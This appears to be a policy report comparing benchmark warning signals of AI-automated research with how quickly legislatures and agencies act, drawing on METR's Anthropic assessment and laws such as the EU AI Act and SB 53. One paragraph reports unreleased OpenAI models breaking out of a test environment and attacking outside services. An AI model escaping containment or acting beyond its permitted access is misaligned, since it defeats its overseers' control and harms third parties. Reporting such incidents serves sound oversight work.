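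At 50% success, METR's 27-hour horizon is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, a difference of 3.6 doublings. If the horizon on real tasks doubled at METR's pace, it would reach 27 hours in about 13 months; at the five-month pace, it would take about 18 months. By this estimate, models would show an ability on a benchmark of well-defined tasks more than a year before they had it in everyday research. A government could use that year if research didn't speed up in the meantime.

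### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Research at Anthropic seems to have sped up already. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, examined the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

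The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

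Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would explain the difference. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that Anthropic's slow past growth and overfitting to benchmarks could both have raised the estimate.

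METR had to rely on judgement to estimate how much of the speed-up was due to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the first gains in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role, and some put the speed-up as high as 12 times in informal polls on the company's Slack. METR gave those answers little weight. wunan, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, had objected to earlier self-reports from Anthropic, arguing that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

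Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so it was not simply a stronger version of the published evidence.

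The finding still matters to governments because AI doing enough research to double the pace of progress would, by most definitions, be the event they want warning of. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration set in its own safety policy. Yet METR found that AI had not independently carried out any major, high-impact model-training task.

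### A single jump or a faster trend

A one-time jump in scores can look like faster growth. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), Anthropic's scores have been rising by about 29 points a year on METR's trend line. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year. A company that gained 15 points at the old rate and another 14 from a single better model would also end the year 29 points up, but it would gain only 15 the next year.

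Mythos, which began a new class of Anthropic models, could be such a jump. dprkay replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data well if growth also becomes 1.63 times as fast. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to make use of the new model raises that to 1.69. A jump on its own doesn't fit, as METR's assessment had already argued, so most of the acceleration remains even if Mythos was a jump. dprkay thinks growth may have been about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and doubled only recently.

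The writer nostalgebraist accepts the faster trend but suggests another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, so Anthropic's speedup could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later. That would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. It would also mean that little of the acceleration comes from AI doing research. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, but outsiders can't tell whether it rules out this explanation.

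A similar dispute followed a second METR report, published on 24 November, about a sudden improvement in how well OpenAI's models predict text. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. If so, a government that responds only to the pace of progress can't distinguish a backlog of human work from automated research, although gains from the backlog would soon run out and automated research might keep speeding itself up.

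### How AI can speed up research it can't do alone

METR's estimate is compatible with the poor results on InnovationEval. AI improves first at tasks whose answers can be checked. Research includes many such tasks, and doing them faster leaves researchers more time for the rest. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

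The size of the effect depends on how much of the work AI takes over:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured in human time, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI does 60% of the work six times as fast, and people do the other 40% at their usual pace, research goes twice as fast, even if no agent completes a project alone.

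The same formula limits how much AI can speed up research while people still do part of the work. If coding is half of the work, infinitely fast coding only doubles the pace. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly thinks other work could limit code output no matter how fast coding becomes, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

Anthropic's figures show that this limit matters. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. Even if that work took no time, the overall speed-up would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35 times. METR's estimates imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone (80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9). To reach that, Claude would also have to save people a lot of time on the work they still lead,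 or have taken over the tasks that had been holding up everything else. The 26% is uncertain because part of Anthropic's index relies on Claude's own ratings.

Agents can save time even when they fail more often than they succeed. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher redoes the failures, the average task takes 0.25 + 0.54 × 3 hours, or about 1.9 hours, which is 1.6 times as fast. If those steps take an hour instead of 15 minutes, the speedup falls to about 1.15 times, and at about an hour and 23 minutes it disappears. The misleading write-ups in InnovationEval therefore matter even for supervised research, because they make checking slower.

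OpenAI's data show heavy use of agents that still need supervision. In mid-August, its agents did 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote. By October, agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI. Running time is a poor measure of useful work because it includes failed attempts. A survey of 101 people at OpenAI is more informative. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, and respondents may have overestimated what the agents contributed, but people who found them useless would be unlikely to have answered that way.

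### The reporting delay in practice

The speed-up at Anthropic also shows how late outsiders can learn about such changes. The first of several causes of this delay is that laboratories use their best models before anyone outside can test them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), points out that public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend. nostalgebraist disagrees and thinks Anthropic's faster trend is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index. If nostalgebraist is right, the public could have seen that progress had sped up, though not why.

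One such delay can be estimated fairly precisely for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was running training experiments on Astra-class models by 20 July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis dated 16 September, about eight weeks later, that includes the model's score on Epoch AI's index. Astra may have been weaker in July, while OpenAI was still training it. But Willison (2026), a software developer, notes that the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from about $150 to $600 between July and late August. His best guess is that employees got access to Astra in late July, which would put the delay at about seven weeks.

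Testing also takes time. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. Its assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks and was published a week later. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models or internal systems.

Outside testers may also get less out of a model than its makers do. On CORE-Bench, the gap between Claude Opus 4.5's original scores in the standard harness and in Anthropic's own harness equals more than five months of progress at the benchmark's overall pace. Outsiders also have less computing power. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's offhand estimate that companies use their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power available to outsiders. Even if the ratio is much smaller, outsiders could miss abilities that appear only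 when many agents work for a long time.

Companies also decide what to publish. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public statement was defensible, but a government that planned to act at a factor of two would have wanted to know how close the estimate was.

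METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this about 16 weeks after 15 July.

| What outsiders learned | Date inside the laboratory | Date in public | Gap |
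|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of activity per human workday | Mid-August 2026 | 6 September | About 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of 2 to 4 hours | October | 18 November | 3 to 7 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch AI's index | Training experiments by 20 July | 16 September | About 8 weeks |
| Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold | 15 July | 5 November | About 16 weeks |

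The shortest gaps are for figures that OpenAI chose to publish, and the longest is for a judgement that required outside access. Four cases can't establish a typical delay, and the table omits capabilities that laboratories never disclosed. But the gaps are long compared with the pace of progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a laboratory whose models have just reached a threshold would have models with about 1.4 times that time horizon after eight weeks, and twice that after 16.

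### The four possible outcomes

A government that relies on a benchmark for warning could face any of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Timely warning | The government learns of the result and finishes its response before research speeds up |
| False alarm | The benchmark crosses its trigger or saturates, but research doesn't speed up within the period the government was preparing for |
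| Late warning | The government learns of the result, but research speeds up before the response is finished |
| No warning | Research speeds up while scores are still below the trigger, or the laboratory never discloses the result |

CORE-Bench could fall under any of the first three, depending on how a government defines the target event. If the event was the start of Anthropic's faster progress in October 2025, the benchmark saturated about two months too late, in December. But METR doubts that AI caused much of that first acceleration. If the event was Anthropic's models plausibly crossing the early-warning threshold, the first date METR assessed was 15 July 2026, a little over seven months after the benchmark saturated. That warning would have been timely only for a government able to act within seven months. If the event is AI completing whole research projects on its own, it has not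 happened yet, so a government that prepared for it in 2026 would have acted on a false alarm.

InnovationEval, the test that most resembles real research, would have failed in the opposite way, by giving no warning. Suppose a government had set a trigger at half of the human paper's gains, because a complete project seemed the most convincing evidence that AI could do research. The best model without prior knowledge of the paper achieved 15% of those gains, so the trigger would not have gone off, even though Anthropic's progress had probably already doubled in speed.

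## How long legislatures take to act on AI

CORE-Bench gave about seven months' warning if the target event was Anthropic's models plausibly crossing the company's early-warning threshold. None of the laws below on advanced AI models went from first bill to binding duty that quickly. The fastest, California's SB 53, took 12 months. The European Union needed more than five years before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

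### Which stage to count

A bill becomes an enforceable law in stages. Someone proposes it, the legislature passes it, an executive usually signs it, it enters into force, and an authority gains the power to punish violations. People often quote the date of only one stage, which can be very misleading about the response time.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. Its obligations have been taking effect in stages since then, as the law firm Cooley explains, and no company had to change anything on the first day. The first bans took effect in February 2025, 45 months after the proposal, and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, after 51 months. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, after 63 months. The response time ends when a measure binds someone, so for general-purpose models it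 was 51 months, or 63 if a rule counts as binding only once it can be enforced.

The measured time also depends on the starting date. Counting from the Commission's February 2020 white paper, which set out its plans for AI rules, would add 14 months. In the United States, a bill that passes may follow an earlier version that failed, and the official record of the second bill leaves out the time spent on the first.

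### The EU AI Act and its postponement

The April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added them during the negotiations and expanded them after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The duties took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the enforcement powers 44 months after it. Those figures are a better guide to how fast the EU responded to a new kind of AI, but a government with no bill under negotiation would probably need longer.

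Other parts of the Act are still years away. According to the trade association Leaseurope, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring and education, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Companies will therefore have to comply 79 months after the proposal instead of 63 for stand-alone systems, and 87 months instead of 75 for embedded ones.

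The EU made that change quickly. The Commission proposed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, as Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force three days later, less than a week before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started. The amendment took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the AI Act itself. Legislators were working from a finished law with a fixed deadline, and much of the change relieved companies of duties due to take effect that summer.

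Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists changes in the Omnibus besides the delay, including new prohibited uses of AI and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. Still, eight months is a realistic estimate of how long the EU takes to amend an AI law when it has a strong reason to hurry, but a poor estimate for writing a new one.

### SB 53 and the bill before it

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to Plural's bill-tracking page, *Artificial intelligence models*, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, the Senate passed it on 28 May, the Assembly passed it on 12 September, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, about 12 months after Wiener introduced it.

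But Wiener had already introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed it, and Newsom vetoed it that September. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) describes SB 53 as a pared-back successor that builds on a June 2025 report from a state working group on AI. Counted from the introduction of SB 1047, California took 23 months.

Counting from SB 53's introduction can also make the process look slower than it was. Wiener added the duty to publish safety frameworks to the bill in July 2025, after the working group had reported, and it became binding less than six months later. The duty therefore took 6, 12 or 23 months, depending on the starting date. Six months would fit within CORE-Bench's seven-month warning, but California could move that fast only because legislators, companies and the governor had already argued about the subject for 17 months.

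California, too, can change a law's start date after passing it. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025), Newsom also signed a bill delaying the state's AI Transparency Act, which was due to take effect in January 2026.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers much of the same subject matter. The legislature passed it in about three months, from March to June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until 19 December. She objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and signed it after the legislature agreed to amend it.

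That agreement required a second bill. According to AI Law Wiki, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on 8 January 2026, the Senate passed it 58–1 on 28 January, the Assembly passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the bill cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, replaced a test based on computing power with one covering developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and moved enforcement to January 2027.

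New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, will take effect about 22 months after its introduction. The legislature passed it in June 2025, about one-seventh of the way through that period. In early December 2026, a year after the governor first signed it, nobody yet had to comply with its requirements.

Neither state's law responds directly to the target event. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that both laws require developers to publish frameworks that apply to models used internally, but neither requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. A company could comply with both without disclosing how much of its research AI was doing. The 12 and 22 months are therefore how long it took to pass general safety laws, and no American legislature has yet passed one specifically about automated AI research.

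### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has passed one notable AI law in much less time. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires online platforms to remove them on request. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the version that became law in January 2025. Congress passed it on 28 April and the president signed it on 19 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The criminal ban took effect that day, four months after Cruz introduced the bill.

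Platforms had another year to set up a removal process, so their duty took effect 16 months after the bill was introduced. Cruz had introduced an earlier version in June 2024, which the Senate passed in December, but the House didn't vote on it before the Congress ended. Counted from that version, the ban took effect after 11 months and the platform duty after 23. In *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan describe how platforms should comply with the duty as the Federal Trade Commission begins to enforce it.

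A law on automated research would probably take longer than the criminal ban. People can obey a ban on publishing certain images without building anything, but developers and auditors would need time to set up a process for assessing models, so the platform duty is the closer comparison.

The bill also had unusually broad political support. BillTrack50 lists 22 Senate sponsors, 11 from each party, and the House passed the bill 409–2. But other bills on the same subject have stalled. One from Senator Richard Durbin would let victims of such fakes sue the people who make or distribute them. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, and in August the law firm Steptoe (2026) still listed that as the bill's latest step.

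### Federal law on advanced AI

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general safety law for the most advanced AI models, which American bills call frontier models, although members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September, as Bullis reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). The White House had acted through executive orders instead.

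The FRONTIER Act is the bill with the clearest timetable. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad discussion draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they and four colleagues introduced the draft's rules on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, one cosponsor was still pressing for a committee to consider and amend the bill in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-August, Everett and Gold judged that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

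Even if legislators had voted quickly on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), its requirements would not have taken effect right away. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to write the main regulations. Large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks and hire an outside auditor.

Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it unless it passes before 3 January 2027. If they reintroduce it that month, keep the one-year deadline and get the president's signature in four months, as Cruz did, developers would have to comply by about May 2028, 22 months after the original bill. If the new bill took nine months to be signed, as SB 53 did, the date would be October 2028, 27 months after the original bill.

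The July text defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it (more than 10²⁶ operations), not by a benchmark score, and the heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending. Benchmarks would still matter in the assessments, because organisations that want a licence to assess developers would have to list the benchmarks they plan to use and explain how they will keep them up to date. They could lose the licence if technological change made their methods obsolete. Saturation would therefore be a reason to replace an assessor's tests, although the bill gives no rule for deciding when a test has saturated.

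Two other proposals more directly address AI that does AI research. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports even on models that companies use only internally. The Institute for Progress quotes the bill's test, which covers a model that "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research without prompting. Such a rule could shorten the reporting delay considerably, though companies and officials could disagree about what counts as material. Representative Ro Khanna has planned a stronger measure, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

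An even broader bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

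More serious proposals followed the election. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a draft of the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

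The three bills are similar enough that a compromise looks possible, but the president may not accept it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects that any AI law in the new Congress will have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, which takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that also favours light regulation, but this does not affect the number of votes needed to override a veto.

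### How typical these cases are

Most bills never become law. In the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, members introduced about 16,000 bills and 274 became law, fewer than 2%. Proposals succeed more often than this figure suggests, because members often introduce the same bill in both chambers and Congress puts the text of many bills into larger ones. Bills backed by party leaders are also much more likely to pass. Even so, a government that planned to introduce a bill when a benchmark crossed its trigger would have to allow for the bill never passing.

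Bills that pass usually aren't quick either. Only 34 of the 274 laws dated from 2023. The other 240 came in 2024 or the first days of January 2025, although some of these were only introduced in 2024.

Official records also make successful bills look faster than they were. Since each Congress lasts two years, the record of an enacted bill can't show much more than 24 months. If an idea takes five years and three Congresses to become law, the record of the bill that passes may show only a few months. Averages based on these records leave out the slowest part of the work, much as lists of saturated benchmarks leave out those still in use.

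In the EU, a proposal stays open until the institutions adopt it or the Commission withdraws it, so the dates are easier to compare. Laws that the European Parliament and the Council agreed at first reading took about 18 months on average, according to Parliament's statistics for 2014 to 2019. They also agreed the AI Act at first reading, but signed it 38 months after it was proposed, about twice the average. The American laws are probably faster than average, because they are among the few that passed.

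### Laws passed within weeks

In an emergency, a legislature can act within days. The CARES Act, which provided about $2.2 trillion in relief during the COVID-19 pandemic, became law eight days after Senate leaders introduced the first version on 19 March 2020. The Senate passed it 96–0 on 25 March, and two days later the House passed it and the president signed it. The official record puts the time from introduction to signing at 14 months, because the Senate put the text into an unrelated tax bill from January 2019.

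The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act even faster. The government introduced it on the same day, 19 March, and it became law on 25 March.

The crisis was obvious in both countries because people were dying and governments were closing schools and businesses. Legislators did not need a measurement explained to them to accept that something was wrong.

Much of the drafting had also been done beforehand. British officials had prepared a pandemic influenza bill after a 2016 exercise and adapted it for the Coronavirus Act. Congress expanded an existing loan programme for small businesses, and the programme could start taking applications for the new loans a week after the president signed the law.

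Finally, the parties agreed to act. The Senate voted unanimously, and the House of Commons approved the British bill without a formal vote. Legislators disagreed a lot about the details, but few wanted to be responsible for a delay.

A benchmark score creates none of these conditions. When CORE-Bench saturated, nobody was hurt and no business closed. Legislators could also have disputed the result, since part of the final score came from corrections to the grading. A score doesn't provide a draft bill, and it gives legislators who already opposed AI regulation little reason to change their position.

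In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Progress. The incident partly tested how Congress responds to something more visible than a benchmark score. Congress had a relevant bill that month, and a member soon proposed adding rules on containment, but five months later it still had not passed a law. The incident did far less damage than a pandemic, so it doesn't prove that Congress would ignore a serious AI emergency. But a dangerous incident and a draft bill were not enough to produce a law while Congress lacked consensus and the president opposed regulation, as *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) describes.

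### Response times by stage

Times in the table run from the date in the second column and are rounded to whole months unless given in days. Dates after December 2026 are those now in law and could change again. The emergency laws mainly provided money or gave governments new powers, so the last two columns don't apply to them.

| Law | Counted from | Passed | Signed | In force | Duties begin | Enforcement begins |
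|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 51 | 63 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 79, originally 63 | 79, originally 63 |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | Proposal, November 2025 | 7 | 8 | 8 | Mainly postpones duties | Mainly postpones duties |
| SB 53 | Its introduction, January 2025 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
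| SB 53 | SB 1047, February 2024 | 19 | 20 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| RAISE Act | Introduction, March 2025 | 3 | 9; amendments 13 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal ban | Successful bill, January 2025 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duty | Successful bill, January 2025 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duty | First bill, June 2024 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 23 | 23 |
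| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduction, July 2026 | Not passed after 4 | – | – | 12 after signature | Not established |
| CARES Act | First version, 19 March 2020 | 8 days | 8 days | 8 days | – | – |
| Coronavirus Act | Introduction, 19 March 2020 | 6 days | 6 days | 6 days | – | – |

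## How long agencies take to act on AI

Agencies can act faster than legislatures when an existing law gives them the power to. The US Commerce Department filed a rule on AI chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Ordinary US regulations take years. Agencies have several quicker routes, but these tend to cover only a narrow set of companies or depend on the companies' cooperation.

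### The steps of an ordinary rule

American regulations generally start with an act of Congress, and an agency then fills in the requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process*. Agencies issue more than 3,000 final rules a year, some on matters as minor as when a bridge opens. The table shows the steps for a major rule, which is roughly one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews such a rule twice.

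| Step | What happens | Usual or legal time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The agency gathers evidence and estimates costs and benefits | No limit |
| First White House review | OIRA checks the draft and can ask for changes | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
| Proposal and comments | The agency publishes the draft, and anyone can object | Often 60 days |
| Revision | The agency answers the comments and rewrites the rule | No limit |
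| Second White House review | OIRA checks the final version | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
| Start date | Companies have to comply | At least 60 days after publication |
| Litigation | Opponents ask a court to suspend the rule or strike it down | No limit |

If both reviews take 90 days each, and the comment period and the wait before the start date take 60 days each, those steps add up to 300 days, or about ten months. That total doesn't include the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments.

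*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), looked at 16 major or otherwise significant rules. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warns that the 16 rules don't represent all agencies or all rules, and the agencies had kept little data on how long their rules took.

The average also varied widely between agencies. In a letter to the White House budget director, Towns (2009), the congressman who had asked for the study, wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission took about one year, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration seven. GAO had chosen four rules from each of four agencies, so the overall average of four years implies an average of about two and a half years for the fourth, the Department of Transportation.

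OIRA changed 10 of the 12 rules it reviewed, five of them in the regulatory text itself. It did not review the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, but avoiding two 90-day reviews can't explain why those rules were more than four years quicker. Preparing the analysis that OIRA expects probably takes longer than the reviews, and some subjects need more evidence than others.

More recent figures are lower, but they are a decade old. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that an economically significant rule took about two and a half years on average, and almost four at the EPA. Rules that began with an advance notice, in which an agency asks for views before it has a proposal, took more than four years. Public Citizen counted from the day a rule first appeared on the government's regulatory agenda, which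 leaves out any earlier work, so its lower figures don't show that agencies have become faster since GAO's study.

An agency may also take a long time to start making a rule. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the Federal Aviation Administration started most of the rules that Congress or safety investigators had called for within two years. A government responding to a benchmark would have to add any similar wait to its response time.

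The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for its main regulations is about half the time that the fastest rule in GAO's sample took, so the Commerce Department would probably either miss the deadline or skip some of the usual steps.

### Rules that take effect before the comments

An agency can skip the proposal stage by issuing an interim final rule and inviting comments after it takes effect. The Administrative Procedure Act allows this if the agency has "good cause" to consider the usual steps impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies often skip the proposal stage, for this and other reasons. In a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010, GAO found no published proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of the rest.

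Courts can reject an agency's claim that it had good cause to skip public comment, and that claim is harder to defend when the agency has known about the problem for months. A benchmark with a trigger set in advance could create this difficulty, because opponents would point out that the agency had expected the score.

An emergency does not give an agency powers that Congress never granted. On 5 November 2021, two federal agencies published COVID-19 vaccination rules without taking comments first. Ten weeks later, the Supreme Court blocked the rule for large employers because it thought the agency had probably exceeded its authority. On the same day, it let the rule for health facilities that receive federal money take effect because it thought the law covered that rule.

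The clearest examples in AI are export controls on chips. Congress exempted these controls from the usual notice-and-comment procedure, so the Commerce Department can issue them without showing good cause. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published the first broad controls on advanced chips for China on 13 October 2022, and the main chip restrictions took effect eight days later. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a modified chip that fell just outside the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) restricted such chips too in a second interim rule, which took effect in November 2023, about 13 months after the first.

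The November 2026 rule deals with another gap, which let Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips rent computing power from data centres abroad that had them. Under the rule, exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million on the bureau's scale of processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

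Even this rule gives data centres that already serve such customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

The three days between filing and start date do not include the time spent writing the rule, which the law firm Wiley called long-awaited in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule's history goes back to January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. That earlier rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence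 Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule came 18 months after the May 2025 announcement. If that announcement counts as the first formal step, the response time was 18 months rather than three days. That count may be too harsh, since nobody knew in May 2025 what the new rule would contain. The Diffusion Rule also shows the risk of rules that an administration issues alone. The next administration dropped it before companies had to comply, although the bureau formally removed it from the regulations only in November 2026.

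Guidance is faster still, because an agency can publish it without any of these steps. It explains what the law already requires and can't create a new duty. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, which had been the rule since November 2023. Guidance may change what companies do by showing them what officials intend to enforce, but it could not require a laboratory to report on automated research unless a rule already did.

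### Executive orders with deadlines

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers report on their most powerful models. The department met that deadline by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. By the end of January 2024, companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests.

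The best American precedent for reducing the reporting delay is the 2023 executive order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report to the government. The requirement was binding and took three months to put in place. The order didn't tie reporting to benchmark results, but officials could have added questions about automated research to the same demand. A president who wanted to repeat this would depend on Congress, which has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically.

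The order's 270-day tasks, due in late July 2024, mostly produced advice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidelines on the risks of generative AI and on secure software development. Its guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models came out on time, but only as a draft. The White House reported that agencies had finished all the tasks on schedule. This was possible partly because so many of them required a document rather than a binding rule.

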